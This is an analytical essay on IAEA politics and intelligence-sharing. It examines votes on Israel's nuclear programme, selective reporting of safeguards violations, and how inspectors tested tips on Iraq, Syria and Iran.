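Support fell by only six votes over these years while opposition grew by 16, so most of the new opponents had probably abstained or been absent before. In a letter the IAEA circulated as *Communication received from the Resident Representative of Israel* (2025), Ambassador Ronen Shaul wrote that a "growing majority" of member states had rejected the drafts. The opponents were a majority of those voting yes or no, but never of the whole membership. In 2010, for example, 51 of the Agency's 151 members voted against.

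The Conference also votes every year on an Egyptian resolution that calls on all states in the Middle East to join the NPT and accept safeguards on all their facilities. By 2014 every state in the region except Israel had joined the treaty, so the call to join could apply only to Israel. The resolution passed that year by 117 votes to none, with 13 abstentions, at the same session that rejected the draft naming Israel. Each vote recorded 130 delegations, and if they were the same ones, at least 45 of the 58 that opposed that draft voted for the Egyptian text.

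The disagreement was therefore largely about whether resolutions should name Israel. The American delegate said in 2009 that a second resolution would be redundant and that its supporters wanted to criticise a single country. Lebanon, speaking for the Arab states, objected that some governments did all they could to keep Israel's name out of resolutions, while other states were accused without solid proof. The Board does name Iran and Syria, but over duties they had accepted.

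After 2015, Arab governments kept "Israeli nuclear capabilities" on the agenda, but by July 2025 they had not submitted a draft resolution for nine years, according to Shaul's letter. They probably stopped because their results were getting worse. Kuwait also raised Israel's programme at the Board in November 2025 under "Other Business", according to Arab Times' *Kuwait stresses need for comprehensive safeguards on Israel's nuclear program* (2025).

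The Egyptian resolution continues to pass easily. It received 120 votes in September 2025, according to Ahram Online's *IAEA General Conference adopts Egypt's resolution on nuclear safeguards in Middle East* (2025). In September 2026 it received 112, with none against, according to *IAEA Conference Adopts Egypt's Resolution* (2026), an Arabic report in the Egyptian newspaper Veto. Israel has not changed its policy in response to either kind of resolution.

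Israel says that it is the one suffering discrimination. At the 2025 General Conference, Israel (2025) complained that it and other "arealess" states could not join the Agency's geographical groups. This matters in practice because the Conference distributes the Board's elected seats by region.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan, both NAM members, have also stayed outside the treaty, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. *The IAEA and Israel*, a commentary from the Israeli research institute INSS, points out that the 2009 resolution did not call on either country to join the NPT, although the Agency places them in the same region as Israel.

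Pakistan voted for that resolution. India abstained, saying that parts of the text were extraneous to the Agency. India also had an obvious interest in not endorsing a call for an outsider to join. No NAM member voted against the resolution, but ten others abstained, including Nigeria, Kenya and Chile, even though the Movement's leaders had condemned Israel's arsenal two months earlier.

The Arab states have a reason to treat their region separately. They face a neighbour with nuclear weapons, which they lack, whereas in South Asia both rivals have them. But the principle that all states should accept full safeguards also covers India and Pakistan. NAM's 2025 paper applied it to every state outside the treaty without naming any, while NAM's regional statements name only Israel.

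India, a founding member of NAM, has also gained more from the unequal rules than Israel has, and is one of the states that benefit most from them. In 2008 the main nuclear supplier governments agreed to let India buy reactors and fuel in return for safeguards on its civil facilities, and its military plants stayed closed to inspectors.

### South Korea and Egypt

A fairer test of selectivity compares states that owed inspectors the same duties. South Korea and Egypt both had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and both had done undeclared nuclear work. The Secretariat reported on them to the Board within three months of each other, and the Board found neither in non-compliance. The fullest criticism of those decisions comes from Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the Agency's safeguards department at the time. His *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) argues that both states had plainly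 broken their agreements.

In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the additional protocol, South Korea told the Agency that it had discovered unreported laboratory experiments at a national research institute. The Director General's report that November listed uranium enrichment, including with lasers, and plutonium separation. Enriched uranium and plutonium are the two main materials for a bomb, but the scientists had handled only small amounts. South Korean officials insisted that the government had neither known about the work nor authorised it.

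In Egypt's case, the Agency's staff found published documents that pointed to unreported material. The report of February 2005 covered 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal, 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds and some fuel rods enriched to 10 per cent. Between 1990 and 2003, Egyptian scientists also irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium, then dissolved them in laboratories that Egypt had not declared. Dissolving irradiated uranium is an early step in extracting plutonium.

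In each case the Board endorsed its chairman's summary instead of passing a resolution. On South Korea, the chairman called the failure to report a matter of serious concern. But he welcomed the country's cooperation and corrective steps, and noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. The Board's reasons on Egypt are less clear, and Goldschmidt partly infers them. He thinks governors gave weight to Egypt's cooperation, the small quantities, the age of some of the work and the fact that scientists had published part of it. He also thinks they did not want to put Egypt in the same category as Iran, and that they had the South Korean decision as a precedent.

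Goldschmidt finds none of this satisfactory. He argues that if publishing a paper excused a failure to declare, a state caught with a secret programme could point to a journal article and claim a minor oversight. Some of Egypt's work was old, but some went on until about the time the investigation began. The Board had also refused to treat small quantities as trivial in Iran, where one of the undeclared activities was testing centrifuges with 1.6 kilograms of uranium gas.

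He believes that politics played a dominant part in the South Korean decision. The Board had not yet formally found Iran non-compliant for far more serious violations, and a referral would have embarrassed South Korea during the six-country talks on North Korea's weapons. He proposed that the Board treat any special report on a state as a report of non-compliance unless the Secretariat said otherwise. He also wanted it to make belated findings against both countries and send them to the Security Council for information only, as it had done with Libya in 2004.

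Goldschmidt's legal argument is strong. South Korea and Egypt had both failed for years to declare material and activities as their agreements required, and the agreements made no exception for governments that cooperated. The claim that the Board was protecting friends of the United States is harder to support. South Korea is an American ally and Egypt receives American military aid, which fits that explanation. But both also cooperated, and Goldschmidt found no sign of military involvement or a systematic policy of concealment, although he says that some of South Korea's early actions could look like attempts to hide past failures. Libya also cooperated and the Board still found it in breach, but Libya had admitted to a weapons programme.

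There are too few cases to separate the effect of friendship with Washington from that of cooperation or the scale of the work. A clearer test would be an American ally that the Agency caught building a bomb, or an American rival that voluntarily reported a minor lapse. Egypt's case also complicates the claim that the Board is harsh on developing countries as such, since Egypt is a prominent NAM member and has led the campaign against Israel's exemption.

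### A lopsided record made of true tips

Neither case began with a tip from another government. Both show how the Board treated violations it knew about, but informants can skew the record earlier by choosing which violations to report. A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to detect.

Suppose twenty states are secretly breaking the same agreement. Ten are friends of a powerful state that passes intelligence to the inspectorate, and ten are its rivals. Its satellites and agents detect eight violators in each group, but it reports all eight rivals and only one friend. The inspectorate investigates the nine tips and confirms every one.

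All the informant's tips are accurate, yet eight of the nine cases concern rivals, who make up only half of the cheats. A rival that cheats has an 80 per cent chance of being exposed, compared with 10 per cent for a friend. Stricter checking of the tips would not change these figures, because the seven friends that the informant detected and protected never appear in the inspectorate's files. Showing that the tips were true therefore does not answer the charge of selectivity.

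The lopsided tally does not prove bias either. An informant that reported everything it detected could have sent the same nine tips if all ten rivals had cheated but only one friend had. To tell the two situations apart, the inspectorate would need to know how many friends had cheated without being reported.

The inspectorate could inspect some states at random, which would find more cheats among the informant's friends in the first situation than in the second. But this works poorly for hidden sites because inspectors have to know where to go. The inspectorate could also find a second informant with different friends. Suppose this informant detects five cheats in each group and reports only the five that are the first informant's friends. The inspectorate would then have cases against eight rivals and five or six friends, depending on whether the two informants had named the same state.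 The record would be more balanced, although both informants would still be selective.

### Violations that Washington kept secret

When a state that supplies intelligence stays silent about a country, historians can sometimes check its archives to see what it knew. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) does this for the United States, using declassified intelligence and policy papers to compare what officials knew about other countries' nuclear programmes with what they disclosed.

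They ask why the United States would choose not to expose states that cheat when it wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that exposure can do harm in two ways. A neighbour that learns of a secret weapons programme may build weapons to defend itself. Other states may conclude that cheating is common and carries little stigma, and so feel less pressure to obey the rules themselves.

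Their mathematical model has three states. One may cheat, one enforces the rules and can see the cheating, and a third sees it only if the enforcer makes it public. The enforcer prefers one violation to two. It hides the violation only when exposure would not make the cheat back down and would lead the third state to start a programme of its own. Otherwise, the enforcer does best by exposing the violation.

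Carnegie and Carson tested this on 13 cases of secret military nuclear programmes from after the late 1960s, when the rule against new nuclear states took hold. They included programmes outside the NPT because the United States treated the rule as universal. They left out Iran because the case was still open, and Syria because Washington did not know more than other governments. For each case, they used internal American assessments to judge whether officials expected the state to comply under pressure and whether they feared other states would follow its example.

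They found that the United States hid the programmes of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In each case officials thought the programme was hard to reverse and likely to provoke others. The United States publicised the other eight, in Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan and, after 1990, Iraq. "Publicised" here includes private warnings to other governments and authorised leaks to the press, so it does not imply that Washington sent the IAEA a tip.

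By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a weapon and would not give it up. American officials feared that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection or eventually build weapons of their own, and that countries further away would refuse to sign the NPT. That July Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the programme secret. *The New York Times* reported on it in 1970 after a leak, but Carnegie and Carson found no sign that the government had authorised the leak.

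Carnegie and Carson doubt the obvious alternative explanation, that Washington hid its friends' programmes and exposed those of its rivals. They point out that India and Iraq were not American allies, and that relations with Pakistan and South Africa changed repeatedly. The United States also exposed the programmes of South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their security. Carnegie and Carson accept that friendship may have mattered in some cases, particularly Pakistan's.

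Their evidence rules out simple favouritism towards allies, but political alignment still had some influence. None of the five hidden programmes belonged to an open enemy of the United States at the time, while the exposed programmes included those of Libya, North Korea and post-1990 Iraq. Carnegie and Carson also note that Washington could more easily build a coalition against "pariah" states such as Libya, which made pressure more likely to work. Hostility therefore helped create one of the conditions under which their model predicts exposure. When the culprit was South Korea, American officials avoided open criticism, consulted nuclear suppliers quietly and used leaks to the press.

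The finding partly supports the non-aligned charge. It confirms that the leading informant withheld what it knew about Israel for political reasons. But the same policy also protected India, Pakistan and Iraq, which were NAM members. Most of the cases also predate the 1990s, when the IAEA began to collect national intelligence systematically. Carnegie and Carson think that the Agency's stronger powers since then have probably made it harder for governments to hide a programme.

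They suggest that this secrecy may have been one reason for strengthening the Agency. The discovery of Iraq's programme, which persuaded most governments to let inspectors use national intelligence, also revealed that the United States had kept quiet about the programme. In their model, if a state knows that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, it can no longer take the enforcer's silence as reassurance, and it may arm itself against a programme that does not exist. An inspectorate that relies on one main informant has a similar problem, because when it receives no tip about a country, it cannot tell whether the informant found nothing or chose not to report what it found.

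## Checking a tip, with examples from Iraq and Syria

Informants choose which violations to report, but inspectors can still find out whether a particular tip is true. They rejected two false claims about Iraq in about three months in 2003, but confirmed a true one about Syria only after 18 years. They used much the same methods in both countries, and most of the difference in time came from how much the accused government let them see.

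### The inspectors' methods

Inspectors can test a document without visiting the accused state. They compare its format, signatures and dates with genuine papers from the same office, and check whether the people it names held the posts it gives them. A document that fails these checks is almost certainly false, but one that passes may still be a good forgery, or a real paper that somebody has misread.

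Satellite images show new buildings and earthworks but rarely what happens indoors. In October 2002 President George W. Bush showed the American public images of rebuilding at Al Furat, a site where Iraq had once made centrifuges for enriching uranium. UN inspectors had known for years that Iraq had turned the site into a repair shop for anti-aircraft missile systems. Robert Kelley, then deputy for analysis on the IAEA's Iraq team, recalls the episode in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*.

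Invoices and customs records show what a state tried to buy. Many nuclear components also have ordinary uses, so inspectors have to work out the purpose from the specifications and the buyer's other projects. In Iraq, the IAEA sent technical experts, customs investigators and computer forensic specialists to trading companies, according to its statement *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*.

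Work with uranium also leaves microscopic particles, and a laboratory can tell from them whether someone has chemically processed or enriched the uranium. In Iraq, inspectors ran three air samplers, collected water, sediment and plants, and drove radiation detectors over about 2,000 kilometres in three weeks. The particles show that uranium was present, but not always how it got there.

A visit lets inspectors combine all of this and question the staff. At first the Iraqis they interviewed insisted on taping the conversations and keeping the tapes. The Agency held the interviews anyway, because it could check the answers against other sources. A refusal to allow a visit is weak evidence of guilt. *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance*, an academic chapter on American intelligence and Iraq, cites Hans Blix's view that Iraq sometimes kept inspectors out in the 1990s for reasons unrelated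 to banned weapons.

### When two tips are really one

When several governments report the same violation, inspectors need to know whether each government learned of it separately. An example with invented figures shows how much this matters.

Suppose inspectors have a list of 1,000 suspected hidden sites, of which 100, or 10 per cent, are real. An intelligence service reports 80 per cent of the real sites and wrongly reports 10 per cent of the innocent ones. It therefore sends 80 true tips and 90 false ones, so a given tip has about a 47 per cent chance of being true. Although the service is fairly accurate, its tips are slightly more likely to be false than true because innocent sites outnumber real ones by nine to one.

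A second service, with the same error rates but its own sources, then examines those 170 sites. It reports 64 of the 80 real ones and 9 of the 90 innocent ones, so the probability that a site reported by both services is real rises to 64 out of 73, or about 88 per cent. If the second service instead passes on what the first told it, it repeats all 170 tips and the probability stays at 47 per cent.

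The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two reporting rates, here 80 to 10, or 8. Odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9 after one tip and 64 to 9 after a second independent one. If the second service only repeats the first tip, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 8 to 9, because the service would pass the story on whether or not it was true.

Services often share some sources but not all, so the table includes a case in which a second service repeats half of the first one's false tips. It also includes a case in which inspectors visit after a single tip. This case assumes that they would find evidence at 72 of the 80 real sites and would mistakenly find it at 2 of the 90 innocent ones.

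| Evidence (invented figures) | Real sites | Innocent sites | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tip | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| One tip, repeated from the same origin | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Two tips with some shared sources | 64 | 45 | 59% |
| Two independent tips | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| One tip, then a visit that finds evidence | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| One tip, then a visit that finds nothing | 8 | 88 | 8% |

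The result also depends on the starting figure. If only 1 per cent of the suspicions were correct, one tip would raise the probability to about 7 per cent and two independent tips to about 39 per cent. Inspectors cannot do this calculation for an actual case, because nobody knows the real error rates of an intelligence service. But it shows why they should prefer a visit to another government's agreement.

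Before the Iraq war, American analysts mistakenly trusted a single source. An Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, claimed that Iraq had built biological weapons factories on trucks. According to Kelley, German intelligence doubted him, but American analysts accepted the German notes of his story without vetting him. Officials leaked the claims, and in February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented them to the Security Council as fact. People who read the leaks and then heard Powell might have thought the speech confirmed them, although both relied on Curveball.

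Secrecy makes this check harder, because inspectors who don't know the sources may not be able to tell whether two tips are independent.

### The Niger letters

In November 2002 the Security Council adopted resolution 1441, which ordered Iraq to readmit inspectors, and they returned on 27 November. The IAEA, under Director General Mohamed ElBaradei, handled the nuclear questions. UNMOVIC, a separate UN commission under Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles.

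One allegation was that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger between 1999 and 2001. Bush repeated the claim that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa in his State of the Union address in January 2003. ElBaradei told the Council that "a number of States" had provided the documents on which the Niger allegation rested. But according to Kelley, the Agency waited several months for the papers until somebody in the US State Department passed them on unofficially.

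The Agency asked Iraq and Niger about the allegation, and both denied it. Iraq also described its relations with Niger and said the reports might have arisen from an Iraqi official's visit to several African countries, including Niger, in February 1999. The inspectors then compared the form, format, contents and signatures of the alleged purchase papers with those of letters from various bodies of Niger's government. They concluded that the papers were "not authentic", and outside experts agreed. Kelley says that the head of the Iraq team needed only hours to show that they were crude forgeries.

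Iraq's denial would have been weak evidence on its own, since a guilty government would also have denied the deal. The comparison with genuine letters was stronger evidence because those letters came from Niger. The number of governments making the claim also turned out to mean little, because, according to the IAEA, the reports of recent uranium deals were based on the same forged documents. ElBaradei called only "these specific allegations" unfounded and promised to follow up any new evidence.

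### The aluminium tubes

Nobody disputed that Iraq had tried to buy large quantities of high-strength aluminium tubes, or that sanctions restricted such purchases. But a CIA analyst thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while Iraq said they were for rockets 81 millimetres across.

The most suspicious detail was the precision Iraq had demanded, which seemed excessive for a simple rocket. The Agency brought in specialists in centrifuge manufacture and asked Iraq for the history of the project. Iraq supplied design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, and inspectors checked these against interviews. They learned that before 1987 Iraqi engineers had measured a few imported rockets and used the measurements to set the original tolerances, the permitted variations in size. The first copies worked badly. Over the following years a series of committees took up the project,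 and the specifications changed each time.

Kelley identifies the model as the Medusa, an Italian air-to-ground rocket. Inspectors had already found thousands of identical tubes in Iraq in the 1990s, and experts had ruled them out for centrifuges. Inspectors could therefore trace the explanation for the strange specification from one document to the next.

ElBaradei reported that the tubes were unlikely to have been meant for centrifuges, and that it was highly unlikely Iraq could have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. The second finding helped because it did not depend on knowing what Iraqi officials had intended.

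The Agency was more cautious about a related claim, that Iraq wanted special magnets for centrifuges. None of the magnets Iraq had declared could be used directly in a centrifuge, but the inspectors thought Iraq probably had the expertise to make suitable ones. They left the matter under review.

### The report of 7 March 2003 and the war

By the time ElBaradei addressed the Security Council on 7 March, his staff had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, 21 of them new to inspectors. They had visited buildings that, according to satellite images, Iraq had built or rebuilt since 1998, and found no sign of renewed nuclear work there. ElBaradei said they had seen "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. He acknowledged that all verification leaves some uncertainty, and asked governments to keep sending information that inspectors could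 act on. According to the United Nations summary, Blix told the same meeting that the remaining disarmament work would take "not years, nor weeks, but months".

NAM wanted the inspections to continue. At a summit in Kuala Lumpur in February 2003, its leaders opposed a war and called on Iraq to comply with resolution 1441. South Africa and then Malaysia, as chairs of NAM, obtained open Security Council debates in which governments without a seat could speak. NAM defended an inspectorate that received Western intelligence because the inspectors were testing that intelligence and the governments that had supplied it were preparing to act without waiting for them.

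The invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei's report. The Iraq Survey Group, the CIA mission that searched the country afterwards, found no weapons of mass destruction and confirmed what the tubes were for. Its head, David Kay, told the US Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong". Kelley objects to the "we", since the inspectors had been right about the nuclear programme. He is defending his own team's work, but the group's findings support him.

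Mathews (2004), in *UN Inspection in Iraq Was No Sham*, also judged that the UN's pre-war assessments were remarkably close to what searchers later found. She put the cost of UN inspections at $25 million to $30 million a year, against about $900 million for the first year of the American search. According to *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance*, the CIA's error went back to the 1990s, when it focused on the few remaining unknowns about Iraq's nuclear programme and missed that inspectors had dismantled it.

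The inspectors had unusually good access in 2003. Iraq was facing an invasion, and ElBaradei thought that growing international pressure might explain why its cooperation had improved in the previous three weeks. The case shows that inspectors can expose false intelligence when a state opens its files, though a government may still refuse to accept the result.

### Dair Alzour

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in Syria's eastern desert. Seven and a half months later, on 24 April 2008, the United States told the IAEA what it believed the building was. An American official, John Rood, briefed ElBaradei by telephone, according to Ynet's *IAEA head slams US for holding back info on Syrian reactor*. The same day the White House publicly accused Syria of having built a secret reactor "capable of producing plutonium" with North Korean help (*Statement by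 the Press Secretary*, 2008).

ElBaradei promised to investigate but objected to the delay. He also said that Israel's use of force was "undermining the due process of verification" (UN News, *UN nuclear agency to probe claim on Syrian installation bombed by Israel*). In June he told the Board it was "deeply regrettable" that inspectors had no chance to establish the facts before the attack (UN News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief dispatches team to Syria*, 2008).

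The complaint was justified. Secrecy before the raid had an obvious military purpose, but the silence afterwards is harder to defend. After Israel destroyed the building, the informants said nothing while inspectors might still have examined the debris, and Syria cleared the site. Satellite images already showed large-scale work there by the end of October 2007, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010).

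A team visited in June 2008 and took samples, which contained a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria replied that the particles came from the Israeli munitions. But it produced no documents to support its account of the building and did not engage substantively with the Agency after that visit, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*.

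In May 2011 the Agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. That wording matched the evidence, because inspectors had never seen the inside of the building but had the tip, satellite images and the particles, and Syria had offered no convincing alternative explanation. The Agency said it could not assess three other locations that Syria had allegedly used for the same project. The Board found Syria in non-compliance that June, in a divided vote.

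NAM kept returning to how the case had begun. Its statement to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2021), repeated the Movement's 2012 request that Israel and others share what they knew with the Agency and, through it, with Syria. It also asked Israel to explain what materials it had used in the attack. Both requests made sense, because the Agency could have used details of the munitions to test Syria's explanation for the uranium, and Syria could have answered the American evidence point by point if it had seen it.

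The Movement was much too kind to Syria, though. The same statement welcomed the country's "resolve to continue cooperating". Syria had promised the IAEA a detailed response in February 2012, and by August 2023 it still had not sent one that resolved the questions, according to the IAEA's 2024 report on the case. Syria did not need to see foreign intelligence to produce records of its own building.

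### What inspectors found after Assad

Syria began to open up to inspectors before rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, met Assad that March, and in June inspectors visited two of the three related locations and took samples. The results came after the overthrow. Samples from one location contained particles of processed natural uranium, and the new authorities said they had no information that might explain them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Finds Uranium Traces in Syria Linked to Site Bombed by Israel*.

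Syria's new government agreed in June 2025 to give the Agency unrestricted access. On 17 July 2026 the government told the Agency in writing that it had discovered a store of nuclear material (Davenport 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). In August Grossi visited the store and Dair Alzour, where excavation was under way.

The Agency reported on 1 September that the building had been a reactor under construction. According to Zappei (2026), in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, digging had uncovered cooling infrastructure consistent with a reactor. The Agency also confirmed its earlier view that the design was gas-cooled and used graphite. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste. Syria had made the fuel at a plant it never declared. Inspectors found no nuclear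 material or equipment at two other locations, though they were still waiting for sample results.

Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* that the Agency considered its outstanding questions resolved and had placed the material under seals or surveillance. The Board unanimously ended the investigation on 9 September, according to *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past* (Liechtenstein, 2026). When the EU gave its support to the resolution, it noted that the Arab Group had proposed it.

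The main American claim was therefore true. Inspectors still had to check each part of it separately, and neither Murphy nor Zappei reports a new finding on North Korea's role. Officials can also be right about a site but wrong about what it holds. Three weeks before the Agency's report, according to Davenport, the news site Axios quoted American officials as calling the newly discovered material yellowcake, a uranium powder, but the inspectors found metal.

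On the day the case closed, Iran's delegation to the IAEA, in *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), criticised the Secretariat's work between 2008 and 2011 and said that conclusions should not rest "solely" on third-party information, satellite images or uncorroborated inferences. That rule is reasonable, but the Agency had not broken it, since by 2011 it also had evidence from its own samples and visit. Iran has a stronger point when it says that the Board acted on an assessment short of certainty. But waiting for certainty would have taken another 15 years, until a new government in Damascus opened the site, and would have let any state protect itself by clearing a site and no longer answering letters.

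### Signs of a badly checked tip

Governments outside the Secretariat seldom see the evidence, but they can often tell whether anyone has tested it. They should be suspicious if an allegation is stated with more certainty when no new facts have emerged. According to Kelley, American intelligence agencies had examined the claim about the tubes and dismissed it. It reappeared in the press in September 2002, and within months the president was repeating it.

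Another warning sign is consulting a narrow range of experts. The CIA asked only the army's ground intelligence centre whether the tubes could be for rockets. The centre replied that ground-launched rockets did not need such high specifications, apparently unaware that Iraq was copying an aircraft rocket. Kelley thinks the Air Force's research laboratory could have recognised it.

Inspectors should also worry when they receive a summary but not the document, or when nobody will say whether two reports share a source. The same is true if the accused state has not had a chance to explain, or if the informant cannot name a finding that would change its mind. In the last case, even a clean inspection does not settle the matter, because the informant can say that the state hid the evidence well.

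An informant also fails to check its own tip if it ignores what inspectors send back. Kelley says that in 2003 American agencies generally disregarded the findings his team passed to them, and that a contact at the US mission in Vienna advised him to give up because "they don't want to hear what you have to say". Mathews wanted inspectors and intelligence agencies to exchange information regularly, so that each could correct the other as discoveries came in. The exchange would need safeguards against misuse by both the informants and the accused state, because it could also pass an inspected country's secrets to its enemies.

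## Confronting Iran with intelligence documents

In 2005 the IAEA learned of a large set of files, supplied by another government, that appeared to describe Iranian research on a nuclear warhead. Inspectors needed Iran's answers to test the files, but they were not allowed to give Iran copies. Iran called the files forgeries and complained that its accusers had produced no documents. The dispute concerns both whether the evidence was sound and whether the procedure was fair to Iran, but both sides have often treated these as one question.

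### The "alleged studies"

The Agency already had reason to distrust Iran. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant near Natanz. Over the next two years inspectors confirmed that Iran had processed uranium and separated some plutonium without declaring either activity. Iran admitted much of this, as well as contacts with a nuclear smuggling network.

By most accounts, the United States obtained the files in 2004. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear questions on Iran unresolved* reports that they were purportedly smuggled out of Iran on a laptop. In an annex on Iran's possible military work, the IAEA (2011) later described more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, presentation slides, videos and engineering drawings. The Agency called them the "alleged studies".

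The files covered three subjects. The first was the "green salt" project, which aimed to convert uranium into a compound that Iran could enrich or turn into metal. The second was the testing of high explosives and fast detonators, which an implosion bomb needs to squeeze its nuclear core evenly from all sides. The third was the redesign of the Shahab-3 missile's re-entry vehicle to hold a new payload. The re-entry vehicle is the section that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere.

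Taken separately, the explosives and missile work might have fallen outside the Agency's mandate, which is to verify nuclear material. A state without nuclear weapons is allowed to build missiles. The case against Iran therefore depended heavily on documents showing that the three projects were connected.

### What inspectors showed Iran in 2008

In August 2007 Iran and the Agency agreed on a plan to settle their remaining questions. By February 2008 they had dealt with six issues, which left the alleged studies. Between February and May inspectors showed Iranian officials material on all three subjects and asked for explanations. ElBaradei reported on the exchange in GOV/2008/15.

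The Agency had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies, as ElBaradei (2008) explained that June in his *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*. Iranian officials could look at the documents but not take them away for their own experts to examine. Electronic copies are also harder to authenticate because they have no paper or ink to test.

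The suppliers of the intelligence had shown inspectors documents that purported to link the uranium project to the missile project, but had not handed them over. Iran therefore could not see the evidence for treating the missile project as a nuclear one. The IAEA acknowledged in 2011 that it had been unable at that time to demonstrate the link to Iran.

Iran replied in May 2008 with a 117-page assessment. It said the documents were forgeries and that anyone could easily have altered electronic files. It accepted that some of the content was accurate, including names of people, places and organisations, but said the real activities had civil or conventional military purposes. For example, Iran acknowledged developing fast detonators and said it had fired two or three of them within about a microsecond of each other, but did not explain what it needed them for. On a design for setting off a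 shell of explosive at many points at once, it said the subject was not understandable and that it had done no such work.

These admissions gave inspectors something to check and made it harder for Iran to dismiss the whole set of files without addressing each item. They did not prove the files authentic, because a competent forger would also have used real names.

In June, ElBaradei told the Board that releasing the less sensitive documents, including those said to connect the three projects, would clearly help his investigation. In September, in his *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* (2008), he called on the governments that had supplied the material to let the Agency share it with Iran. He also told Iran to say which parts were correct, which it thought were fabricated and which concerned non-nuclear work, and to support its answers with records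 and access to individuals. He reminded governors that inspectors had not detected any nuclear material in the alleged studies.

Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador, complained that one member state had accused another without presenting any documents. Western diplomats answered that Tehran had never identified what was false and kept inspectors away from the officials who might know. Both complaints had substance, but neither side's failure excused the other's. Washington could have released more papers whatever Iran said, and Iran could have explained its detonators without seeing the originals. Iran stopped engaging substantively with the questions after August 2008.

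### The case for forgery

Gareth Porter, a historian and journalist, gave detailed evidence that the documents were forged in a 2009 article for the news agency IPS. Soltanieh told him that the papers, which supposedly concerned some of Iran's most sensitive military secrets, had no security markings, and that letters attributed to defence ministry officials had no government seals. A senior IAEA official, speaking anonymously, confirmed that Soltanieh had raised the missing markings with inspectors and was right about them. But the official said this was "not a killer argument", because the governments that supplied the papers might have removed the markings.

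Porter asked why an intelligence service would remove something that helped prove a document genuine. It might do so to protect its source, since a stamp or copy number can reveal whose copy leaked. The inspectors could have asked, but the official gave the impression that they had not.

Porter's best example is a May 2003 letter from an engineering firm to Kimia Maadan, the company that other papers connected to the green salt project. The Agency's copy had handwritten notes naming people who appeared elsewhere in the files. Iran then showed inspectors an original without the notes. The Agency argued that the original demonstrated a direct link between the files and Iran. Porter objected that the letter had nothing to do with green salt and that only the notes were incriminating.

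He was right about that. The original shows that whoever assembled the files had a genuine Iranian letter, but that person could have been either a forger who added the notes or a spy who copied them. The IAEA official suggested that Iran had whited out the notes or that the sender had kept a second original, but did not say that anyone had asked the firm.

Porter also contrasted this investigation with the one into the Niger letters, which inspectors had exposed as forgeries by comparing them with genuine correspondence. The contrast is a little unfair to the Agency, because Niger was not the accused state, whereas Iran held the best samples for comparison and was itself under investigation. Still, the Agency had not publicly described any forensic tests of its own, and it had not told the Board about the missing markings.

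According to a 2006 Washington Post story that Porter cites, American scientists at Sandia National Laboratories ran computer simulations of the missile designs. The results suggested that the designs were for a nuclear warhead but that none of them would have worked. A forger might make that kind of mistake, but so might engineers early in a real project.

### What inspectors could corroborate by 2015

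The IAEA answered some of this criticism in its 2011 annex. It said it had questioned the supplying government at several meetings about its forensic work and its sources. More than ten other states had also provided information, including financial records and details of purchases and travel. Inspectors had since seen further documents that did connect the uranium project to the missile. The Agency judged the information "overall, credible".

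Outsiders could not check how many of the reports were independent, so the number of states is less reassuring than it seems. The Agency's own work was better evidence. Its inspectors had interviewed people involved in the activities and a member of the smuggling network, studied satellite images and scientific papers, and met a foreign weapons expert who had worked in Iran.

A fuller test came in 2015, when Iran was concluding a nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. Iran gave the Agency written explanations, held technical meetings and opened several places to inspectors. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) reports the results.

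Inspectors or Iran itself confirmed some of the claims in the files. Inspectors visited two workshops that the files connected to the missile project, and the workshops' features and equipment matched the descriptions. Iran confirmed much of the information on how it had organised the work, but denied that any of this formed a weapons programme. It also confirmed that the foreign expert was in Iran between 1996 and 2001, but said he was there to help produce nanodiamonds. It acknowledged work on setting off explosives at many points in flat and cylindrical arrangements, but not in the hemispherical form that would suit a bomb.

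Other claims looked weaker. The uranium conversion process was "technically flawed" and worse than the one in Iran's declared programme, so it would be an odd choice for a bomb. Inspectors also downgraded one indicator that Iran had made neutron sources, the devices that start a bomb's chain reaction. They had received no new information since 2011 on preparations for a nuclear test or on the warhead's firing system.

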